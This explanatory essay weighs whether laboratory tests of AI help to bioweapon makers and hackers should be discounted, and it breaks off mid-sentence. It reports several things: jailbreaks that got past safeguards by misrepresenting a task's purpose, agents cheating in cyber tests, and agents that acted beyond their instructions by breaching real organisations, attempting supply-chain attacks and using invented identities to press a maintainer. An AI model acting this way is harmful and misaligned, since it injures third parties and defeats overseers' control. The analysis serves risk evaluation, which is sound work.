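# Arguments for discounting laboratory demonstrations of AI misuse capability

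## What laboratory demonstrations are and what it means to discount them

A laboratory demonstration of AI misuse capability is a result, obtained under controlled conditions and without real victims, showing that an AI system can do something useful to an attacker. The imagined attacker is usually someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon or to break into computer networks. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon run these tests before they release a model, and academic groups and government institutes run their own. James Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, counts twelve developers with published safety policies. These policies generally commit a developer to adding safeguards or withholding a model if the model's tested capabilities cross a set threshold. The safeguards are refusals, classifiers and access limits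 meant to stop a deployed system from giving harmful help.

Critics argue that many demonstrations provide little evidence of real-world harm. To discount a demonstration is to give it less weight as evidence of such harm than it first seems to carry. A discount may be slight or total, and may or may not be justified. Judging whether it is justified requires knowing what kind of test produced the result and which step between the result and harm the critic doubts.

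### The kinds of demonstration

Red-teaming is testing in which people play the attacker and try to get harmful help from a system. In expert red-teaming, the testers are virologists, chemists or security specialists, and they produce transcripts along with their judgement of how dangerous the answers were. Google, for instance, asked specialists whether its Gemini models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites this exercise as typical of assessments in which people judge outputs without trying to use them. The paper also says that red-teaming tends to stop once harmful content appears, without testing what a user could have done with it. Reports also seldom record what the tester would have managed with an ordinary search engine.

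A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which testers score and compare systems. Many consist of questions. One virology benchmark that James Zhang describes has 322 questions, written by PhD-level virologists, about situations in laboratory work. Another, LAB-Bench, has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on skills such as interpreting figures. The result is a score that is easy to produce and to compare across models, but the test involves no user.

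Other benchmarks, such as the cybersecurity collection Cybench, set simulated tasks for AI agents, which are systems that use software tools over many steps, running commands and reading the output. Testers put the agent in an artificial environment, such as a practice computer network with known weaknesses, and record whether it reaches a goal. The results depend heavily on how many attempts the scoring allows. "Pass@5" counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, and "pass@100" if any of a hundred does. James Zhang asks which of the two better matches the time and money a given attacker has. An agent's result is closer to real-world action than a written answer is, because the agent has taken the steps itself, though in an environment built for the test.

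None of these tests measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise have. Measuring it takes an uplift study, an experiment that compares people who have AI access with a control group that does not. In text-based studies, participants answer questions or write plans. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours on sets of biology problems and found that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). In a larger Amazon study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts write attack plans in a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenario, some with a pre-release model and some with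 only a search engine. Sixty-seven specialists graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

In uplift studies in a physical laboratory, participants carry out a procedure and researchers record whether it worked. These studies are slow, expensive and rare. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot with ten participants, far too few for a statistically significant result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices.

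The designs differ so much that their results should not be compared directly. For example, a fourfold gain in answering questions does not predict a fourfold gain in laboratory work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing uplift estimates from written tests with those from laboratory work, and asks evaluators to measure five things separately: finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure.

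### From a result to harm

Suppose a red team reports that a model spotted the mistake in a failed laboratory procedure. Before that transcript tells us anything about harm, five claims have to hold:

1. The system produced the output.
2. A real attacker could obtain it.
3. That person could use it.
4. It adds to what the person could do without AI.
5. The addition changes how often attacks harm people, or how badly.

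Each of the familiar objections disputes a particular claim. Complaints about hand-picked examples and unrepeated results concern whether the system produced the output at all, or would do so again if someone else asked, which outsiders often cannot check. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) audited about 100,000 published benchmark results. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairings, only one party had reported a score, and 96.5% of the entries it examined lacked at least one basic detail needed for reproduction. The audit covers AI benchmarks of every sort, so it shows how the field reports results, not whether any given misuse result is wrong.

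The objection that conditions were contrived mostly concerns whether an attacker could obtain the output. Testers may switch safeguards off, or use elicitation (prompting, tools, extra training and repeated attempts) that an outsider could not match. How much this objection should count depends on how well the safeguards hold in practice, and the evidence on that is not reassuring. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting information with possible harmful uses despite the safeguards. This figure is self-reported and applies only to the models the participants used.

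Two objections concern whether an attacker could use the system's output. The first is about the operator, the person who directs the AI system during a test. An expert operator knows what to ask and notices when an answer is wrong. This objection also applies to obtaining the output, since a novice may never ask the question that produces a useful answer. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this, as AI systems working alone often outscored the novices they were assisting. The second objection is that the output was only text, which does not supply tacit knowledge, the know-how that is hard to put into words.

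The objection about missing comparisons concerns whether the output adds anything, and the Amazon results show why that matters. Reviewers rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69% of chemical cases and 68% of radiological ones, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material gain over the search engine only in the radiological domain. No one could have seen that difference from the quality ratings alone.

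Critics say that capability claims have been treated as risk claims at the last step, from a real gain to more or worse harm. A capability claim states that a system can do a given task under stated conditions, whereas a risk claim states how much the system's availability changes the likelihood or size of harm. Inferring risk from capability requires a threat model, which is a stated account of who might attack, by what route and with what resources. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* observes, for example, that state programmes may gain proportionally less than amateurs because they start from a higher level, but that even a modest gain could matter more if a state programme made it. The same measured uplift can therefore imply quite different amounts of harm, depending on the attacker.

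An objection weakens only the demonstrations that depend on the claim it attacks. The objection that a model only produced text does not apply to an agent that broke into a simulated network, because the agent's text carried out the attack. Nor does a complaint about missing controls apply to a randomised uplift study, which has a control group.

### Construct validity and external validity

Researchers who run trials have older names for two ways a seemingly sound result can mislead. One is poor construct validity, which means the test doesn't measure what it is meant to measure. According to James Zhang, when OpenAI assessed its openly downloadable model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, one test was labelled tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, and the best models scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. The score may be a good measure of how well models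 answer questions about laboratory practice, but it has a construct validity problem as a measure of skill at the bench, because no one in the test did any hands-on work.

A result has external validity if it holds for people, settings and systems other than those tested. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 specialists who had run uplift studies. One had studied AI in legal work using law students because practising lawyers cost too much, so the findings might not hold for lawyers. The problem is worse in misuse research because researchers can't recruit terrorists and have to use students and professionals instead.

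Neither fault is necessarily a reason to worry less. One specialist in Paskov and colleagues remarked that a person who has never used AI may show hardly any uplift, but might succeed at the same task after six months of learning the tools. A study of beginners would then understate what a patient attacker could do. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes a template meant to limit such extrapolation. A well-scoped claim specifies the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect with its uncertainty, the comparison group and the period, and includes a statement that anything broader needs further evidence.

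### Discounting as a likelihood ratio

So far "less weight" has been a figure of speech, but probability theory gives it a definite meaning. Take the hypothesis that releasing a certain model would make a serious attack by a non-expert materially more likely, and a reader who gives it a 10% chance before seeing any test. A red team then reports a dangerous-looking answer. How far the reader should move depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the result is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

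likelihood ratio = P(result | hypothesis true) ÷ P(result | hypothesis false)

To update, one multiplies the prior odds by this ratio. A prior probability of 10%, for example, is odds of 1 to 9. If the red team would get such an answer 90% of the time from a model that was dangerous in this sense, and 18% of the time from one that was not, the ratio is 5. The odds become 5 to 9, and the probability rises to 5/14, or about 36%.

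Now a critic objects that the testers were leading virologists who could have gotten a dangerous-looking answer from almost any competent model. If the critic is right, the result had a 90% chance of occurring if the model is dangerous and, say, a 60% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.5, the odds become 1.5 to 9, and the probability that the model is dangerous rises only to about 14%. The figures are invented, but discounting a demonstration always moves the likelihood ratio towards 1. At exactly 1, the demonstration provides no evidence and the reader's estimate stays at 10%.

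An objection is a good reason to discount a demonstration if it shows that the result would have been nearly as likely had the system been harmless. An objection can be true without showing this. For example, no real attacker takes part in any laboratory demonstration, and defenders of testing reply that discounting results for that reason would dismiss all the evidence available before harm occurs.

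### Weak evidence of danger is not evidence of safety

Discounting a positive result can bring the reader's estimate back to 10% but cannot by itself take it lower. If a hospital finds that it contaminated a blood sample, the positive test no longer counts, but the patient has not been cleared. She is as likely to be ill as she seemed before the test. Lowering the estimate below 10% requires a result that is more probable if the system is harmless than if it is dangerous, which is to say a likelihood ratio below 1.

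An uplift study that finds no significant difference between its groups can be such a result, but its strength depends on the study's power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect. Take the narrower hypothesis that AI access produces a gain of a certain size on the task tested, again with a prior of 10%. A small study with 30% power will miss a real gain 70% of the time, and will correctly find no gain 95% of the time when there is none. Its null result therefore has a ratio of about 0.74 (70%/95%) and lowers the probability from 10% to roughly 7.6%. With 95% power, the same finding has a ratio of about 0.05 and lowers the probability to around 0.6%.

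Much of the public record looks more like the small study. Vaccaro and colleagues tabulate nine public uplift evaluations on harmful tasks. Six of them, including one with 15 teams and another with 24 participants, reported no significant effect. Before anyone claims safety, Vaccaro and colleagues want studies to have 95% power to detect the smallest worrying effect and to use equivalence tests, which check whether an effect lies inside bounds fixed in advance. Their example of a worrying effect, a fivefold improvement, seems too lax because the largest ratio in their own table is 2.5. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that uplift studies should describe how AI changes what people do and should not aim for statistical power at all. That is reasonable for learning how uplift works, but a study designed that way can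 offer little reassurance about safety.

A null result, even from a study with high statistical power, applies only to the pathway tested. One specialist whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed stressed that failing to see uplift on one pathway does not rule it out on others. In the Amazon study, a gain counted as material only if it reached a tenth of the scale and stayed significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons, both in plans written from scratch and in plans revised with the model's help. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that corrections of this kind can hide real risks. Gupta and colleagues report that in the chemical domain, the model's help with the operational side of revised plans came close to the threshold, so "no material uplift" there means only that any gain fell short of a demanding test.

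## Contrived test conditions

People who test whether an AI system can break into computers usually make the job easier than it would be for a criminal. They switch off the system's safeguards. They may tell it which weakness to exploit, or start it inside a network that a real intruder would first have to enter. They let it try many times, and often nobody is defending the network it attacks. Critics conclude that success in these tests is a poor guide to what a criminal could do with the same system.

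The objection is stronger when a test grants several of these advantages at once, because their effects multiply. Suppose a system completes an attack in 30% of test runs, but a real attacker has a one in two chance of getting the system to cooperate, a one in two chance of getting into the target's network, and a one in five chance of finishing before somebody notices. The attacker's chance of success is then 30% × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/5, or 1.5%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a few modest advantages can together make a small threat look large.

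The calculation assumes that the attacker cannot get around the obstacles the testers removed, and that the testers did not make the task harder. Either assumption can be wrong. Cyber security is the best field for checking them, because testers can usually tell quickly whether a break-in worked, and AI systems have attacked real organisations as well as simulated ones.

### Published vulnerabilities in 2024

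A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended, and an exploit is the code or series of actions that takes advantage of it. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public database of short descriptions of known flaws. Owners are often slow to install repairs. A one-day vulnerability is a flaw that is public but still unrepaired on the target, and a zero-day is one the software's maker does not yet know about.

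For *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues collected 15 one-day flaws in open-source software and reproduced each in an isolated environment. They built an agent on OpenAI's GPT-4 and gave it the description of the flaw, a web browser, a command line and search results. The agent exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (86.7%) in at least one of five attempts. Two widely used scanning tools and agents built on nine other language models exploited none. Without the descriptions, the GPT-4 agent still identified the right flaw a third of the time, but it exploited only one of the 15 (7%).

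The headline figure depends on the five attempts. The agent succeeded in 40% of single runs, a figure that appears in the paper's results but not in its abstract.

Whether the description was an unfair hint depends on the attacker. Someone who targets unpatched machines already has the description, because the database is public, so the 86.7% figure came from a realistic starting point. The 7% figure is the relevant one for someone looking for unknown flaws, who would have no description. Fang and colleagues made the same distinction, concluding that their agent was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them.

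Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, pointed out that Fang and colleagues' agent could search the web, and that he had found public exploits for 11 of the 15 flaws they tested. Most of these exploits were a few lines long, and all were linked from official database entries. He thought the agent had probably fetched existing code and run it, but he could not check because Fang and colleagues had withheld their prompts and code. When he gave GPT-4 only the description of one flaw, it failed, because the description lacked a detail that the public exploits supplied. He added that 15 flaws are a tiny share of the thousands reported each year, and that choosing flaws the researchers could easily reproduce may have favoured simple ones.

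Rohlf's argument removes most of the support for the idea that GPT-4 could invent exploits. It does much less to weaken the idea that GPT-4 could attack unpatched machines, because criminals can also find existing exploits online. The argument also weakens the paper's cost comparison. Fang and colleagues estimated that a successful exploit cost $8.80 with GPT-4 and $25 with a human expert, who they assumed would need half an hour at $50 an hour. If the database entry links to a working exploit, the human may need far less time.

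Later tests have removed the advantages that Rohlf identified. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, including several members of the 2024 team, reported in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that groups of cooperating agents could exploit real flaws they had not been told about. For *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan had agents write exploits for a flaw in QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript, with no public exploit to copy. He published his code and raw data so that others could repeat the experiment. According to Anthropic's *N-days*, the company's model Claude Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent security patches to the Firefox browser. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it noted that real attackers also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

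Irregular, an outside evaluator, tests agents on current off-the-shelf products with no planted flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on the easy tasks rose from 14% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Rohlf was probably right about GPT-4, but his objection hardly applies to the models of 2026.

### The UK institute's simulated networks

A working exploit against one program is only part of an intrusion. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore builds cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to chain many steps across several machines. Its range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates it would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reported that the model finished the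 range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later saved version of the same model finished 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished 3 of 10 on "Cooling Tower", a second range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment and that no model had completed before.

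Three successes in ten attempts are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so Mythos Preview's rise from 3 to 6 could be luck. The reported score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on "The Last Ones" also varies. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives it as 2 of 10, and AISI later gave it as 3 of 10. Other evidence suggests that the change in Mythos Preview was real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* attributes part of the public disagreement over the model to there being two versions, an early one that was close to GPT-5.5 and a much stronger one that followed in April. A sceptic and an enthusiast could therefore each cite a sound test of "Mythos Preview" that used a different version.

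AISI disclosed the contrived conditions of its test. The agents began with access to the network, which had no active defenders and lacked common defensive tools, and they faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms elsewhere. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access, but that it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The test conditions are a reason to discount the headline, but not AISI's full conclusion, which already accounts for them.

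AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. The US security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its design. The range has encrypted internal traffic, separate workstations for administrators and automatic protection on individual machines, and its builders planted no route for an attacker to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. In December 2026, AISI announced that two models had solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

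Some of the old advantages remained, and a new one crept in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the caveats in AISI's report:

- AISI had disabled the models' safeguards.
- No security team, human or automated, responded to the intrusion.
- One Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on.
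- A set-up error put the models further inside than AISI had intended, though still without login details.

The missing security team matters most. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours, which would give an alert team many hours to notice something. Peter Haigh of the NCSC, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, said the results were not proof that AI could compromise any hardened organisation, or evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Real networks contain forgotten machines and old software that AISI's simulation left out, so the artificial setting may have made some parts of the attack harder.

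For results of this kind, the objection that the targets were undefended has become much weaker since April 2026, but the objection that nobody was watching is almost as strong as before.

AISI's other much-quoted result of the year, reported in September 2026, came from a test of whether models would carry out supply-chain attacks unasked, against targets outside the scope of their task. Such attacks reach their victims by tampering with software the victims rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The test was run in simulation, with the models' cyber classifiers (separate filters that detect and block requests for help with hacking) switched off. The model also began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, according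 to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*.

AISI named simulation awareness as the main limit on the findings, because the model may have behaved differently after picking up signs that its surroundings weren't real. This matters a great deal for AISI's question of how often a model oversteps its instructions. It matters less for misuse, because a criminal would order the attack, and the share of runs in which a model attacks unasked does not measure how often it would succeed under orders. The result does show that GPT-6 Astra could carry out such an attack in full in a simulated setting. It does not show how the model would fare against real people reviewing real code, though an incident in July 2026 offers some evidence on that.

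### When tests understate capability

Defenders of testing reply that laboratory tests can underestimate how much an AI could help an attacker. Testers work to a deadline and a budget, while a determined attacker may put in more effort, build better tools and learn from each failure.

AISI's own methods are good evidence that test conditions can understate what a model can do. In its collection of short cyber tasks, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, to compare models over the years. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can no longer calculate the task length at which they begin to fail. On "The Last Ones", AISI allowed 100 million tokens, and performance was still rising at that limit. AISI also said that more tokens, better software around the model or human guidance could each improve the results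 on Zero Energy.

Models fail some tests for reasons other than a lack of ability. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, reviewed hundreds of agents' step-by-step records and gathered findings from other evaluators. In some benchmarks, errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failed tasks. Supplying a missing tool often raised performance by over 10%. Evaluators also scored refusals as failures, which makes a model look incapable of tasks it only refused to do, and an attacker who can remove the refusals could still use that ability.

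The same records show errors in the opposite direction. Kirgis and colleagues describe agents that found the answers to hacking exercises in online posts, and others that exploited faults in the scoring program. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models AISI examined had cheated in its cyber tests, in between 7.8% of runs (Mythos Preview) and 14.1% (GPT-5.4). A score that counted such runs as successes would overstate ability at the intended task. Whether it would also overstate the capability for misuse depends on the kind of cheating. Looking up an answer that exists only because the task is an exercise inflates the score, but getting in by a route the examiners had forbidden may not, because a real attacker would not have to follow their rules.

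The strength of this reply depends on the attacker. A state agency can employ specialists for months and may well get more out of a model than AISI did in a few weeks. An ordinary criminal probably cannot, because AISI has expert staff and sometimes sees models before their release, and few gangs could match its elicitation. AISI said that its Zero Energy results show the models' minimum capability, which is fair as a statement about what the models can do on that network. But the tests were run with safeguards switched off and no security team, so the results do not set a minimum on what an attacker would achieve elsewhere.

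### Repeated attempts

A model that fails seven times in ten sounds unreliable, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so:

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. At that rate, someone who ran it ten times on a network like "The Last Ones" would have about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7^10) of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent. On this view, a score that allows many attempts does not exaggerate the model's capability, because it measures what a patient attacker would achieve.

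The 97% figure is less reliable than it looks. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true rate as low as about 7%, and at that rate ten tries would produce a success only about half the time. Attempts may also fail for a shared reason. In the 2024 study, a 40% success rate per run would predict success within five runs for 92% of the flaws (1 − 0.6^5), but Fang and colleagues found 87%. The agent failed on two flaws in every run. One of them was in a website whose menus the agent could not operate, so more attempts of the same kind would not have helped.

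The formula also takes for granted that failure is cheap. On a practice range it is: Fang and colleagues put the average cost of a run at $3.52, and nothing else happened when a run failed. On a defended network a failed attempt may alert someone. Suppose that after each failure there is a 50% chance that the defenders notice and shut the attacker out for good. The attacker reaches a second attempt only by failing unnoticed, with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, reaches a third with probability 0.35², and so on. The chance of success within ten attempts is then

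0.3 × (1 + 0.35 + 0.35² + … + 0.35⁹) ≈ 0.46

Detection of that kind lowers the figure from 97% to 46%. It hinders a spy who wants one particular ministry's files far more than an extortion gang that will take money from any company. After being caught, the gang can move to another company, so a failed attempt again does it little harm.

An attacker who makes many attempts must be able to recognise which one succeeded. Someone who gains control of a network knows at once, because they can run commands on its machines. A novice who asks a model ten times how to carry out a difficult laboratory procedure might get ten different answers, three of them correct. Without the skill to tell which three, the novice has to test them, and each wrong answer uses up materials and time. A score of 97% over ten attempts would then measure the chance that at least one answer is correct, not the chance that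 the novice succeeds. Scores that allow many attempts should therefore be discounted only a little for hacking, but much more in fields where checking an answer is slow or takes expertise.

### How long "safeguards off" stays unrealistic

OpenAI responded to the Zero Energy results by saying that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the public version has stricter safeguards and requires extra vetting for wider access (TRT Haber, *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*). This is the most intuitive part of the objection, because if the public cannot get the model AISI tested, the result seems to concern a product that does not exist.

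A test that removes a model's safeguards can make it look several times as helpful to a criminal as the version most people use. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models for help with romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of executives, using only simple tricks that a criminal might try. Of more than 20,000 graded responses, 88.5% were refusals or too generic to use, and 5.6% contained material that was ready to use or better. Among models that somebody had retrained to remove their safeguards, 22.5% of responses contained such material, about four times the overall share.

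By December 2025, the red team at the UK's AISI had also found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested, according to DSIT's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The time needed for one kind of bypass, a general method that defeats a model's rules across many requests, had risen about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Several hours of expert work will deter a casual offender but is a small obstacle for an organised group, at least until the developer notices and closes the account.

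The models that Mai and colleagues found most helpful were open-weight models, which are the bigger difficulty for the objection because any capable user can create the "safeguards off" condition. A model's weights are the numbers that determine its behaviour. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, run it in private and train away its refusals, and the developer can't monitor its use or take it back.

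James Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year, a figure repeated in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. If that holds for hacking, a freely downloadable model would match Mythos Preview (April 2026) between October 2026 and April 2027, and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) between March and September 2027. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task the best models complete reliably had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, the best models would manage tasks about 2.4 times as long as a model six months behind could, and almost 6 times as long as a model twelve months behind could.

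These dates are rough. The lag estimate covers general ability, and open models could be further behind or closer in hacking. Forescout, a security company, reported that the two most capable models it tested at finding and exploiting flaws were the open-weight Kimi K2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out within about a month of each other. That suggests hardly any lag, although Forescout could not have freely obtained Mythos Preview. The lag could also grow if developers who now publish their weights stop.

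The size of the discount therefore depends on the date a claim refers to. A safeguards-off test of a closed model deserves a substantial discount as evidence of what criminals can do this month, but only a small one as evidence of what they will be able to do a year later. Governments and companies that need a year to replace old systems have reason to care more about the later date.

### Attacks on real organisations

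In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved a handful of important decisions. The model's safeguards were on, but the attackers got past them by misrepresenting the purpose of the work.

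Dan Goodin reported in *Ars Technica* that month that several security researchers were unconvinced. Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that other defenders could use to recognise the intrusions and check its account. The attackers had used mostly ordinary, freely available tools, and few of their attempts had worked. Some researchers also doubted that hackers could get the model to work more independently than its legitimate users did. Anthropic itself reported that Claude had exaggerated its findings and had sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, which made success harder to recognise than on a practice range.

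Anthropic's estimate that the model did 80 to 90% of the work deserves little weight. It comes from Anthropic's own records, nobody outside the company has checked it, and a model could do that much of the work in a campaign that would have succeeded without it. These doubts matter less for the simpler claim that hostile users got a model with its safeguards on to take part in intrusions into real networks. Critics mostly disputed how independent and how new the activity was, and few denied that it had happened. If that claim is true, it is evidence against the idea that attackers cannot obtain what testers obtain. But the low success rate is what one would expect if real defences matter as much as the critics of testing say.

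In 2026, AI agents breached the systems of real organisations with no malicious user involved. In July the software platform Hugging Face disclosed a breach, and OpenAI later confirmed that its own agents had carried it out during an internal cyber test. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during its tests. In September the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and read public and non-public files. Help Net Security describes all three disclosures in its report on the supply-chain simulations.

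Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, or 8%, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cyber classifiers AISI had disabled. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) quotes AISI's report on the most serious case, in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used invented identities to press for its approval. The project's maintainer spotted the code and refused it. Simon Willison quotes AISI's technical paper, which describes the agents' attempts as unsuccessful and says that AISI knows of no resulting harm.

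Agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, neither of which was built to be solvable, so their ability to break into networks is not limited to practice ranges. In AISI's later simulations, GPT-6 Astra often got its malicious code accepted, but a human maintainer stopped the one real attempt that AISI describes in detail. One refusal cannot establish a rate, and the two cases involved different models, but the refusal is a reason to treat the 29.2% as a result about simulated reviewers.

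AISI called its evidence mixed on whether the agents in the July incident treated their targets as real, in a statement that Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* reproduces. This uncertainty matters a great deal for judging whether such systems can be trusted with internet access, but it hardly affects the question of capability, because a successful intrusion demonstrates the ability to intrude whether or not the system treated its target as real.

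The incidents provide much less evidence about malicious users. Developers and government evaluators ran these agents with large budgets and, in some cases, with models that the public could not get or whose safeguards they had switched off. A criminal would have to obtain a comparable model. They would also be trying to profit from the break-in without being caught, and none of the agents had to do that. Only AISI's account includes how many runs ended without incident, so the others give no success rate. However, the agents in AISI's incident had no instructions to attack the people and organisations they attacked, and an operator who wanted those targets could have directed every run at them.

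Cases with a hostile user and a known model would be better evidence, but they are scarce. In late 2026 an attack disabled some of the UK Department for Work and Pensions' online services for days. Engadget calls the attack AI-powered, but neither Engadget nor TRT Haber names a model or explains what the AI contributed. TRT Haber reports that the government had not said who was behind the attack.

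## Expert operators

AI developers usually hire specialists to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because a layperson often cannot tell a dangerous answer from a silly one. But specialists also bring their own knowledge to the conversation. Critics say that when a virologist and a model together produce a workable plan, part of the ability belongs to the virologist, and an attacker without that training would get much less from the same model.

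*AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (The New York Times, 2026) includes two examples of what a specialist can add. An anonymous scientist asked Google's Deep Research tool for a protocol for making a virus that had once caused a pandemic, and received an 8,000-word answer. He thought it was partly wrong but could still have helped a malicious person a great deal. However, he could tell which parts were wrong, which a novice probably could not have done. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, obtained a recipe from Anthropic's Claude for a toxin meant to sterilise rodents, and said that a biologist could adapt it to people fairly easily. Anthropic disagreed about the danger. Even if Esvelt is right, Claude did not explain how to turn the toxin into a weapon, and an attacker would need to be a biologist to do so.

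Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has recorded oral histories of cold war bioweapons programmes, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that people who need a model's help will not know when its advice is bad.

### David Relman's testimony

David Relman is a microbiologist at Stanford University who has advised the US government on biological threats. In the summer of 2025 an AI company hired him to test a chatbot before its release. He told The New York Times in April 2026 that the chatbot had explained how to make a notorious pathogen resistant to treatment, then described how to release it to kill as many people as possible. He was so shaken that he went for a walk. A confidentiality agreement prevents him from naming the chatbot. The company added some safeguards after his tests, but he thought they were inadequate.

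Relman said the chatbot was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it", which counts against the critics because at least some of the plan did not depend on his knowing what to ask. But his earlier questions had set the direction of the conversation, and a novice might never have gotten that far.

Relman's account is good evidence that a model could produce a plan of this kind before its release, and that a qualified person took the plan seriously. It does not show whether the plan would have worked, what a novice would have obtained, or what Relman could have written with a search engine. Because he cannot name the model, nobody else can repeat the test. His alarm is also hard to interpret, because a microbiologist may fill in the missing steps in a plan without noticing, so the plan can look more complete to him than to someone who needed it.

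The newspaper also collected more than a dozen transcripts from testers and showed them to seven specialists. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". OpenAI, Google and Anthropic replied that the conversations lacked the detail someone would need to cause harm. Both sides judged the transcripts by reading them, and reading cannot establish whether a transcript would help someone cause harm.

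### How much error-catching matters

A simple model shows how much of a result might depend on the operator. Suppose that a project turns on five decisions, all of which have to be right. The system proposes an answer to each and is right with probability a. The operator catches and corrects a share c of the wrong answers. If the decisions are independent of each other, then:

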